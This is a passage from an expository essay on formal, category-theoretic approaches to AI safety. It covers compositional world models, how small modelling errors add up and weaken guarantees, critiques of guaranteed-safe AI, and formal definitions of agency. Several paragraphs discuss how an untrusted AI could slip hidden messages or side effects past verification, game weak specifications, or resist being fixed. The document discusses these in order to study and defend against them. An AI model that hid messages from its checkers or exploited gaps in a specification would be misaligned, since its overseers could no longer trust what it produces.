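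But G = 2, R = 1, F = 2 is also a steady state of the whole, and neither copy has a matching one. The 1 that the rabbits gain from the grass cancels the 1 they lose to the foxes. Steady states are therefore lax, like reachability in Petri nets. Libkind and Myers expect this to be common, and suggest deriving as much as possible from the parts and then studying the difference.

Maps matter for safety because Lyapunov functions are maps too, so certificates should combine when the systems they certify are combined. Libkind and Myers left this to future work, and Capucci and Myers have since supplied one case with their assume-guarantee result.

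### What exists by late 2026

The theory covers a wide range of systems, but the software is newer. Evan Patterson's announcement, *CatColab* (2024), described the tool as a demonstration under heavy development, and Carlson (2025), in *CatColab 0.2*, still called it experimental. The January 2026 version could simulate Petri nets and check whether they can reach given arrangements of tokens, but it could compose only some kinds of model. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (June 2026) extended composition to every kind the tool supports. It also added a picture of how a model's components fit together and let users build, compose and simulate systems of polynomial equations like the ones above.

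This tool works for modelling but is not yet a safety tool. Its reachability check is a first step towards safety checking, but neither 2026 release announcement describes supermartingales, Lyapunov functions or proofs about neural controllers. The connection to Julia, a programming language with a large library of categorical simulation code, ran a single proof-of-concept analysis in June.

CatColab doesn't implement Libkind and Myers's theory either. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) explains that CatColab uses double categories for a different purpose, and that ARIA's programme may develop software based on the theory.

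### Comparison with existing tools

Category theory doesn't let us state anything new. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, notes in a LessWrong comment that proof assistants such as Lean can already encode the mathematical foundations of physics, engineering and economics. Collaborating on models isn't new either. SysML v2 is a language for describing engineered systems, and No Magic's *Magic Collaboration Studio / Teamwork Cloud and Services* (2026) describes a commercial tool for it that already lets teams comment on and review several branches of a project.

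The possible advantage is less work. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes how public health modellers can keep a diagram separate from its mathematical meaning, build it from modules, and convert it into another type of diagram. Libkind and Myers's theory, like Capucci and Myers's single rule, could also save work on theorems. The theory groups systems into "doctrines", such as those that share variables and those that pass outputs to inputs, and needs one proof of how composition works for each doctrine.

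There is little evidence that categorical tools save time or reduce errors. *Double Categories of Open Systems* describes how a team used Catlab, an earlier categorical tool, to recreate part of the UK's main COVID model. This attracted epidemiologists who had helped run Canada's COVID modelling, so specialists find the approach interesting. But recreating a model shows that a tool can express it, not that the tool is quicker or less prone to error. A fair test would give the same mixed system to two teams, one using Lean and its libraries and the other using a categorical tool, and compare the hours they spent and the mistakes they missed.

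AI also weakens the argument that a general theory saves labour. If an AI system can prove a new composition theorem in an afternoon, it matters less that a general theory would have made the proof unnecessary. People reviewing the models would still benefit from having only one language to learn.

### How small modelling errors add up

A certificate holds in the world model, which may differ from the real world. One way to measure the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that, from every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true distribution in total variation.

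The effect on a supermartingale is easy to calculate. Replace V by 1 wherever it is larger, which leaves the certificate valid. If two distributions are within ε of each other, the averages they give to a quantity between 0 and 1 also differ by at most ε. In the real world, then, the average of V can rise by up to ε at each step, even though it never rises in the model. A bound of p in the model therefore becomes

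p + Tε

over T steps in reality. With p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000, a guarantee of one in a million becomes about one in ten.

Errors can actually add up this way. Suppose the model leaves out a fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step and always causes a disaster. The probability that it occurs within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote, where they say that the verified property should then hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps.

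A better proof would hardly reduce the total, which would still be about one in ten even if p were one in a trillion. To bring the total down to one in 100,000, ε would have to be about 9 × 10⁻⁹. To be 95 per cent confident that an omitted fault is rarer than that, engineers would need to watch more than 300 million steps without seeing it. They would then be relying on testing again, on a scale that few systems allow.

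One response is to shorten the period the guarantee covers. Over ten steps, the same error adds only 0.001. But a hundred such periods in a row bring the total back to 0.1, unless engineers correct the model or stop the system in between. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can rescue it, and a proof that looks a couple of steps ahead can be enough.

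Such monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, contrary to one critic's reply on LessWrong, because the proof deals only with p, leaving Tε to the monitor. But a monitor can only help with errors that show up before the damage is done, and the omitted fault in the example gives no warning.

Ammann's other response is to make the model deliberately vaguer. In the tank, V is still a valid certificate if the probability of rising is anything from 0 to 1/11, even if it changes at every step. As long as the true probability stays in that range, nobody needs to know its exact value, and there is no ε to add. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation, because the model allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. But a vaguer model can weaken the guarantee. If the probability of rising could be as high as 1/2, the chance of overflow could be as high as one in three, and no valid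 certificate could give a lower bound than that.

### Physics, people and enemies

The best-known critique of the approach is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

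Dickson also accuses the approach's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can include probabilities, so a proof that the chance of harm is at most 1 per cent would count. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does allow this, but the reply does not answer Dickson's main point, because a bound of 1 per cent also depends on the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a DNA synthesiser's products stay below a set level of risk. Dickson objects that predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a cautious check needs much less. It could compare each protein the DNA codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse any sequence that might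 help a virus enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

Ammann's idea shows that narrowing a question can make a problem approachable, though Ammann concedes that the full system is beyond current capabilities. The idea also covers only one kind of harm. It misses toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone, and DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell, an example Dickson mentions. Each further route to harm needs its own check, and biologists would have to think of every route for the checks to be complete.

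A world model can represent people as a set of possible behaviours, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them. This may work for pedestrians near a slow delivery robot. For someone talking with a persuasive AI, the set might have to include almost anything a person can do, and then hardly any output would pass. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann had already accepted much of this difficulty in the post, which excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The post recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where individual differences tend to average out.

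**Difficulty of specifying harm.** Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Harm is hard to specify even for ordinary software. Another commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The designer can prove that the program does what they want, but proving that it never harms any other system would require a description of every other system, including its bugs.

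Ammann's answer is to specify less. For a given use, engineers define which states are acceptable, such as a range of voltages, and prove that the system stays within them. This works if the system can cause harm only by affecting a variable in the model. The database server is not in the model, so the bug could still cause harm while every variable in the model stayed in range.

An untrusted AI might hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one possible. The AI could then only give the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit, whereas a choice among 1,024 acceptable solutions could convey ten. This limits hidden messages, but it doesn't prevent harm if the only solution has a harmful effect that the world model leaves out.

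Attackers can also exploit the physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken into formally verified systems this way, and they propose building up from simple, tamper-evident devices with proofs of their own. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication, and accepts that this works only if one can trust the hardware. Unlike a random fault, an attacker looks for the state in which the model is most wrong and steers the system there, so ε has to hold in every state, not just typical ones.

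Dalrymple and colleagues give two general replies to doubts about world models. One is that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions along one path, while a guarantee needs them along every path the system might take, in a form that people can audit.

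Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a formal model only moves the difficulty, and would rather people listed the threats directly and asked why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Which approach is better depends on how much of the danger comes from interactions too complicated to follow by hand. A formal model of a power grid can reveal a chain of failures that no list includes. For disinformation, though, most of the work would go into defining the terms.

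### From finding proofs to auditing what they prove

Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with these guarantees only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He expected AI to help find proofs, but thought the bottleneck came earlier, in modelling and specification. AI has improved very quickly at finding proofs. Ammann replied to Dickson that success rates on a standard benchmark had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level and proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

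Stronger automated provers remove much of the difficulty of finding proofs, but they make it more important to get the specifications right. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes trust as concentrating in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. A correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, and strong provers make such proofs easy to produce.

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that each item in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line. Requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input fixes the problem. These two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of requirements for an electricity grid, and an AI that searches for the easiest design to certify may find the gaps before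 the engineers do.

Assumptions can also fail by contradicting each other. Suppose one team models a power grid assuming that demand never exceeds 50 gigawatts, and another team assumes that it reaches 52 every winter evening. Combining their models produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. The prover could then certify any controller, even one that shuts down the grid, and the proof would pass every check because each step follows logically.

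Strong provers can help with auditing too. An auditor can use one to try to derive 0 = 1 from the assumptions, which would expose a contradiction like the one about demand. An auditor can also use one to look for the worst behaviour the specification still permits, which would immediately turn up the empty list. Ammann's thesis calls for tools that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions like these. These methods can't find problems with things the model leaves out. If the model has no variable for a hospital's backup generator, no counterexample will include a generator that fails to start.

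A compositional language could also be most useful to people here. As with the classifier built from 99 identical boxes, a reviewer could study each standard component once and then check the wiring. CatColab's picture of how a model fits together is a step towards this kind of review. But a mistake in a standard component would appear in every copy. Researchers could measure the benefit by planting errors in large models and comparing how many of the errors auditors find with and without the categorical tools.

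### Where the model is nearly the object

Verified software has the best record of any use of formal guarantees. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its world model mainly describes how a programming language and a processor behave. People designed both to follow written rules, so the model can come very close to what it describes. The original 2009 proof still left a gap, because it assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware were correct.

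The HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested such proofs in practice. According to Ammann's thesis, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. This is valuable evidence independent of the proofs, because the attackers were free to exploit anything the proofs had assumed. Their failure shows that the assumptions were good enough to keep intruders out, but not that the helicopter would fly safely, which also depends on the weather, the engine and the pilot. The result supports formal verification in general rather than category theory, since seL4's proof used the conventional proof assistant Isabelle.

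Ammann adds that the effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the system, and AI can reduce that effort. Omohundro also argues that engineers should design new systems with verification in mind instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is realistic for software, because engineers can rewrite a program until a proof succeeds.

Electrical grids are harder to model than software but easier to model than society. Engineers know the physics well and can measure the equipment, but storms, wear and customer behaviour add error. Monitoring and cautious ranges are most useful here, because many failures develop over several steps and a backup controller has a definite action to take.

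When an AI is used in an open-ended social setting, such as advising a government on economic policy, people may change their behaviour in response to its advice, which would make the model of society inaccurate. Citizens also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and a longer proof would not solve either problem. In its 2024 call, ARIA hoped eventually to have one composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, where engineers can read all of the code they are modelling.

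## Formal definitions of an agent and their use in safety

A certificate for a grid controller limits what the controller can do in a world model, without anyone having to decide whether the controller has goals. But many of the most serious worries about AI concern agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. Unlike a program with a bug, an agent might try to stop people from fixing it if the fix would keep it from reaching its goal.

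With an exact definition of "agent", developers might be able to test whether a trained network is one, prove limits on what certain agents will do, or deliberately build systems that aren't agents. These uses all require a definition that separates the systems people worry about from the rest. If the definition is so broad that it includes rocks, a positive test gives no reason to worry about a network, and developers can't build a system that isn't an agent.

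A good way to test any definition of an agent is to apply it to a rock, a thermostat, a lookup table with a fixed response to every input, a firm, and a language model that voices several characters in a story. Most people would agree that the rock is not an agent but disagree about the others.

### The agent as whoever sets the parameter

In the framework of Capucci and colleagues, an agent sets the parameter of a parametrised lens and receives the feedback on it. Its goal is a selection function, which has the form

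ε : (X → R) → P(X).

Here X is the set of choices, R is the set of outcomes, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. A function k from X to R gives the outcome of each choice, and ε(k) is the set of choices the agent would accept given those outcomes. If outcomes are numbers and the agent maximises the outcome, ε(k) contains x exactly when k(x) is at least as large as k(x′) for every alternative x′.

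Take a thermostat with the choices "heat" and "off", a target of 20 degrees, and the temperature ten minutes from now as the outcome. Let ε(k) contain whichever choice brings the room closest to 20. The room is at 17 degrees in every row but the second:

| Situation | Outcome of "heat" | Outcome of "off" | ε(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cold room | 19 | 16 | heat |
| Room at 21 degrees | 23 | 20 | off |
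| Heater disconnected | 16 | 16 | heat or off |
| Cooler wired in by mistake | 14 | 16 | off |

A real thermostat reads only the current temperature, so in the last row it would choose "heat" and make the room colder. At 17 degrees, a selection function that returns "heat" for every k fits the device better. A modeller could also treat the resident who turns the dial as the agent, with target temperatures as the choices and the thermostat as part of the surroundings.

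The definition permits all three descriptions. Capucci and colleagues accept this and remark in a footnote that agency belongs to the model someone has chosen, not to the thing being modelled. Their framework is a language for describing agents that someone has already identified, so it can't be used to detect agents.

The choice of boundary can change the predictions. Suppose two divisions of a firm each decide whether to undercut the other. Each earns 2 if neither does and 1 if both do. If only one does, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Two agents who each maximise their own earnings will both undercut, because undercutting pays more whatever the other does. A single agent who controls both divisions and maximises their total earnings will undercut in neither. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Capucci and colleagues use it to show that merging two players into one can give a completely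 different solution. The firm's actual prices could show which description fits better, but only after someone has proposed both.

For neural networks, the framework identifies the agent as the training procedure, because the parameters are the weights and gradient descent sets them. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and nothing sets them, so the deployed network, which is what people worry about, is part of the process rather than an agent. A modeller can instead treat the network's outputs as the choices, but must then supply a selection function, which is the goal an auditor was hoping to discover.

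### States that can be read as beliefs

Another approach is to start with a physical system and determine whether one can consistently interpret it as having beliefs and goals. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as a rational agent to predict what it will do.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, made the idea precise for beliefs. An interpretation map ψ assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution over the hidden states h of some outside world. The observer also attributes to the system a model κ, where κ(h′, i | h) is the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and sends the system the input i. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input i takes the system from state m to state m′,

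ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h) ψ(h | m) ÷ (total probability of i).

The sum runs over all h. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, so the belief attached to the new state must be the one a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief and the input. This requirement does not apply to inputs that κ treats as impossible.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. Suppose the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and a count of 0 means the two biases are equally likely. Each head then doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. A count of d therefore stands for odds of 2^d to 1, so a count of 2 stands for an 80 per cent belief that the coin favours heads.

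But the same counter can equally well be interpreted as choosing between a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time and one that lands heads one-quarter of the time. Under this interpretation, each head triples the odds that the coin is the first one, and a count of 2 means 90 per cent confidence that it is. Both interpretations satisfy the equation exactly, and nothing inside the counter supports one over the other. A third interpretation gives the outside world only one possible state, so there is nothing to learn about it. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a trivial interpretation of this kind.

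The condition is also too strict for real hardware, which isn't perfectly reliable. Suppose that, from some state of a finite machine, an input that κ allows can lead to every state. All the states must then carry the same posterior belief, so the belief never changes. A memory chip that could jump from any state to any other, even with a probability of one in a trillion, therefore has only trivial interpretations. A usable version of the condition would have to tolerate small errors.

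Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which actions earn rewards but the system sees only partial evidence of the true state. The attributed model κ now also depends on the system's action. A system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold:

- its interpretation map is consistent;
- in every state m, its output is the best action for someone with the belief ψ(m).

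They check the definition on a problem from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine's output changes when this number reaches 0.1188.

The reward is only part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. The beliefs must be consistent but needn't be true, so the definition covers agents that are wrong about their surroundings. This is useful for safety work because a misinformed system can do as much damage as a well-informed one. But the definition requires complete knowledge of how the internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption. It also excludes approximate reasoning, so a trained network whose beliefs were consistent only to six decimal places would not qualify.

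### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* why an auditor who can't inspect a system's internal states would find it difficult to recognise an agent from its behaviour. They pair an imagined environment with a success signal that the system can't see, and treat the system as trying to maximise the chance that success occurs at least once.

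Every system is optimal for some goal of this kind. If success is impossible, for example, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter requirement is a goal that the system's behaviour serves better than any other behaviour would. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a goal exists exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. For a lookup table, one can construct such a goal by supposing a world in which a single departure from the table makes success impossible, so that following the table is the only optimal behaviour. The full proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

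Under the theorem, a language model at temperature zero has a goal for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal, because it always picks the most probable next word. No such goal exists at any higher temperature, because the model's choices are then random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.001 would therefore eliminate the goal, though a tester would hardly notice any difference in what the model writes.

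McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for recognising agents from behaviour. It shows that asking whether some goal fits the behaviour is useless, but an auditor can still ask whether a simple goal fits and predicts well. The framework doesn't yet rank goals, and they suspect that ranking them will require limits on memory and computation.

The paper also shows that goals are hard to separate from beliefs. In its example, a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, and if it fails, it enters environment Y, but it can't tell which one it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. Only the first success counts, so the best policy is always to choose B, which raises the overall chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. An auditor who saw only the choice of B might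 conclude that the system was sure it was in Y, even though Y was unlikely.

### What a good regulator must contain

In 1970, Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." If every competent AI system contained a model of its surroundings, auditors could look for the model and inspect it. But the theorem is weaker than the title, because it covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complicated.

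Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers all of them. Their theorem concerns a controller and an environment that interact in discrete steps, without randomness. The controller has an action for each of its states x, and a rule for its next state after each sensor reading. The environment moves from state y to a new state, and produces a reading, in response to each action. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The controller is a good regulator if some set R of pairs has three properties:

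- R is not empty;
- R lies inside G;
- the step after any pair in R leads to another pair in R.

The observer then attributes to each controller state x the belief ψ(x), the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. The set φ(x) of all y for which (x, y) is in G represents what the controller wants. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

According to the theorem, R has the three properties exactly when at least one belief is non-empty, every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x), and the beliefs update consistently. Consistency means that the belief attached to the next state includes every possibility in ψ(x) that the action and the reading don't rule out, so the controller may forget information but can't rule out something that might be true.

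For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set is 19 to 21 degrees. Starting with the heating on at 19, the system runs through

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

These four pairs make up R. The state "on" therefore stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the heating is on, a reasoner who believes the room is at 19 or 20 expects 20 or 21 next. A reading of 21 then rules out 20 and leaves only 21, which is one of the two temperatures in the belief for "off".

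The observer's choices still matter. If 18 degrees also counts as good, the observer can keep the same R or add the pair (on, 18), which leads to (on, 19). Adding the pair makes "on" stand for 18, 19 or 20 degrees. If every pair counts as good, every device is a good regulator of every environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore stress that someone must choose what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it does it.

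Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop. Like a rock, it has only one state, so its belief never changes, however complicated that belief is. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and suggest that systems differ in how "intertwined" they are with their surroundings. They have no measure of this yet.

One candidate measure is how much information the controller's state gives about the environment. In the thermostat's cycle, the room is at 20 degrees half the time and at 19 and 21 a quarter of the time each, so its temperature has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether the heating is on reduces this to 1 bit, so the thermostat's state gives half a bit of information, while the doorstop's gives none. This measure could exclude trivial beliefs, but it couldn't identify agents, because a thermometer would give all 1.5 bits and controls nothing.

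The theorem also does little to help an auditor find a model inside a network. To write down ψ, the auditor needs R, and finding R requires already knowing how the system and its environment behave together. The proof uses only sets and functions, although earlier categorical work inspired the definitions.

A related result does give a stronger kind of model, but only under demanding assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a family of theorems from control theory. They consider an environment that nothing else influences, a controlled system called the plant, and a controller that observes the plant. They then assume that:

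- from any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there;
- once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

Under these assumptions, the controller works like a simplified copy of the whole system. A map μ takes the states of the whole system onto those of the controller, and applying μ after a step gives the same result as applying μ first and then letting the controller take the step. If each environment state also occurs in exactly one state of the whole system, the controller is a model of the environment alone. One example is a harbour gate that has synchronised with the tide and now runs off its own clock. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this sort yields a consistent interpretation in terms of possibilities, which connects the control theorist's idea of a model to the Bayesian one.

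They find the one-to-one assumption hard to justify, and point out that a controller that must keep responding to noise violates the assumption about its next state. The thermostat above violates the next-state assumption too. If the heating is on at 19 degrees, it stays on, but if it is on at 20, the room reaches 21 and the heating turns off. A language model that keeps responding to its user would be even further from meeting it.

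### Active inference as a way to build agents

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as parts of one process. An agent uses a generative model to predict what it will observe. The agent revises its beliefs when the predictions fail, and acts to bring its observations closer to what it expects. For example, a prediction that my arm will rise can serve as the command to raise it. *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023) presents the theory as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

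*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) makes the most direct safety claim. It defines an agent as a generative model together with a controller for it. In the simplest case, the model predicts the next state and observation from the current state and an action. The controller takes a belief and an observation, and returns an action and a new belief. When joined, the two form a closed system that can run without outside input, so the agent can simulate the future before it acts.

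The new element is the interface between them. In ordinary active inference, the same actions and observations are available at all times. Smithe uses polynomials, which generalise lenses, to let the possible inputs depend on the system's current configuration. For example, a person who closes their eyes can no longer see their surroundings. *Polynomial Life* (2022) had already used polynomials to describe the boundaries of living systems.

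Smithe sees several benefits for safety. A plan becomes a sequence of steps, each of which must fit the one before, so a computer can check the plan the way it checks types in a program. People could write goals as formal statements, and an agent could pursue a goal only after someone had certified it as safe within stated bounds. Agents that manage other agents could give them formal specifications.

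A well-typed plan can still be unsafe. If an agent uses a bank's software, the type checker can reject a plan that makes a transfer before logging in, but not one that logs in and transfers the money to a thief. Certification would have to rule out the second plan, and for this Smithe refers to the ARIA programme and to Dalrymple and colleagues. The safety claim therefore depends on the same world models and specifications as before, and has the same difficulties. Smithe presents this as work in progress, so there are no experiments to judge it by.

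The definition doesn't work as a test for agency either. It gives the types of the model and the controller but doesn't require the controller to choose good actions or revise its beliefs correctly. A one-state model with a one-action controller satisfies it, so a rock counts as an agent under the definition if someone models it that way.

### Inference that composes and inference that may not

CyberCat Institute's *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent* (2024) raises a harder problem for anyone who hopes to check such agents part by part. Passive inference means working out hidden causes when the prediction rules are fixed. Suppose a process f produces y from x, and g produces z from y. Write f†[π] for the process that reasons backwards from y to x, given prior beliefs π about x. Then

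(f;g)†[π] = g†[π;f] ; f†[π].

To reason back through the whole process, one reasons back through g and then through f. The prior for g is π;f, the prediction obtained by applying f to π. The equation closely resembles the chain rule behind backpropagation. According to the post, Smithe proved it, though some people probably knew it already.

As an example, suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.5. It runs hot with probability 0.8 if it is faulty and 0.2 if it isn't, so overall it is hot half the time. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is hot and 0.1 if it isn't. If the alarm sounds, reasoning back one stage gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine is hot. Reasoning back another stage gives

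0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

as the probability of a fault. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole process at once gives the same answer.

Exact backward reasoning often takes too much computation, so engineers train approximations. If the forward processes f and g are fixed, training the approximation for g until it converges and then training the one for f leads to the correct answer. Hedges's institute and Smithe conjecture that training both at once also works.

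In active inference, the agent learns the forward processes at the same time. Suppose learning changes f until it predicts that the machine is hot only 10 per cent of the time. The probability that the machine is hot, given an alarm, then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the backward step learned for g is out of date even though g hasn't changed. The post conjectures that, because of this dependence, a system assembled from such parts can fail to reach true beliefs even in an environment that never changes. The example shows why the parts can't be trained in isolation, but neither it nor the post proves the conjecture.

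The post presents this failure optimistically, suggesting that the resulting "emergent" behaviour might account for intelligence and creativity. But the failure would be bad for safety, because an auditor could approve every part and still not know what the assembled agent would believe.

### The five systems compared

None of the three definitions excludes any of the five systems, although some of them qualify only in a trivial way:

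| System | Agent sets a parameter | Agent has an interpretation | Structured active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes, with one option | Yes, with a belief that never changes | Yes, with one state and one action |
| Thermostat | Yes, but so is the person at the dial | Yes, and its state carries some information | Yes, if someone supplies a model |
| Lookup table | Yes, with a selection function that ignores outcomes | Yes, with a goal that only this table serves | Yes, with a controller that ignores its beliefs |
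| Firm | Yes, as one agent or many | Yes, depending on the boundary | Yes, as a manager of smaller agents |
| Language model with characters | In training, gradient descent; in use, whatever the modeller chooses | Yes, perhaps one per character | Yes, as one agent or several |

Economists sometimes need to treat a company as one decision-maker and sometimes need to look inside it, so it is sensible to allow more than one answer to what counts as the agent. In active inference, *As One and Many* (2024) describes when a group of agents can count as a larger agent. The group must maintain a "Markov blanket", a boundary that carries all the influence between inside and outside. A group can fail this condition, which makes it more useful than a definition that always applies.

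The language model is the most important case for safety. Suppose it is writing a story about a detective and a murderer, and we treat the text so far as its internal state. One interpretation map could take that state to the detective's beliefs, such as that three suspects remain, and another could take it to what the murderer knows. Both could update consistently as the story goes on. Goals are harder to attribute, because an interpretation has to explain all of the output, and neither character's goal explains the other's lines. The goal of telling a good story might explain both. A safety auditor needs to know whether any of these goals would persist once the model had real tools and was no longer writing a story, and a consistent interpretation of the story can't show this.

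### Causal definitions and competence at many tasks

Definitions from outside category theory have made more progress on excluding trivial cases. Kenton and others, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), define an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently. This excludes a rock and a lookup table filled in at random. A lookup table produced by training might qualify, because training in a different world would have produced a different table. Biehl and Virgo point out that this definition takes the system's creation into account, while their own covers only the finished machine. Whether the thermostat is an agent therefore depends on whether one includes its design process. The device itself would keep choosing "heat" if someone wired in a cooler, but an engineer who knew about the cooler would have built it differently.

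The causal definition also suggests a way to measure a selection function instead of assuming one. A selection function records which choices a system would accept for each possible k, so the causal definition in effect requires those choices to change with k. An experimenter could alter the consequences of a system's actions, retrain it or let it adapt, and record its new choices. Retraining a large model could be expensive, and the result would still depend on which changes the experimenter tried.

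The other comparison is with a theorem by Richens and others (2025) that general agents contain world models. Virgo and colleagues cite it as work on extracting world models from agents trained on multiple tasks. Competence at many tasks reveals more than competence at one, as a simple example shows. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.7, and a system can choose between lighting the lamp at least n times in its next 100 presses and lighting it fewer than n times. A system that always picks the likelier goal will choose "at least" up to n = 70 and "fewer" from n = 71. An observer can infer the probability it relies on, to within about one percentage point, from these choices without inspecting the system's internals.

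A doorstop can't pass such a test, since it has only one way to behave. This excludes the trivial cases that the good regulator theorem allows by considering only a single task. But the lamp test reveals what a system expects to happen, not what it would try to achieve if left to choose a goal. Two very capable systems could give identical answers even if one had no goals of its own and the other had a dangerous one.

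### What a useful definition would have to do

A definition of an agent is useful for safety only if it leads to a test that people can run on a trained network, with its noise and approximations, and that predicts behaviour better than existing measures do. One existing measure comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and others, 2018), which uses Bayesian methods to compare how well goal-directed and mechanical descriptions explain a system's behaviour.

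Suppose a robot has turned left five times, each time towards a lamp. "It heads for the lamp" and "it turns left" explain this equally well. The lamp is then moved to the robot's right. If the first description gives a right turn a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, a single right turn changes the odds by a factor of nine in favour of the first. The theorem about deterministic systems limits this comparison, because turning left can also be described as a goal. The comparison works only if the method favours simple or natural goals, and people have to decide in advance which goals those are.

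A fair trial of a categorical definition could use networks whose goals the researchers already know. They would train one group of networks to reach an object in a maze, and a second group to copy the first group's recorded movements without any reward. In the original mazes, the two groups would behave almost identically. The researchers would then use the definition's test, Orseau and others' method and an ordinary statistical predictor to forecast what each network will do when the object moves or two controls change places. If the definition's test gave the best forecasts, both for these networks and for language models with planted goals, safety auditors would have a reason to use it.

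## Modelling the institutions that oversee AI

Rules for AI developers can reduce harm even if nobody can read a model's internals or decide whether it is an agent. A fine for skipping a safety test, for example, changes what a company does without changing how its AI works. According to CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023), simulating markets and supply chains in which AI makes the decisions would give regulators evidence they lack.

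### Open games

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, break games into pieces called open games, each with four components:

- a set Σ of strategies for the players inside;
- a play function, Σ × X → Y, which turns what the players observe into their moves;
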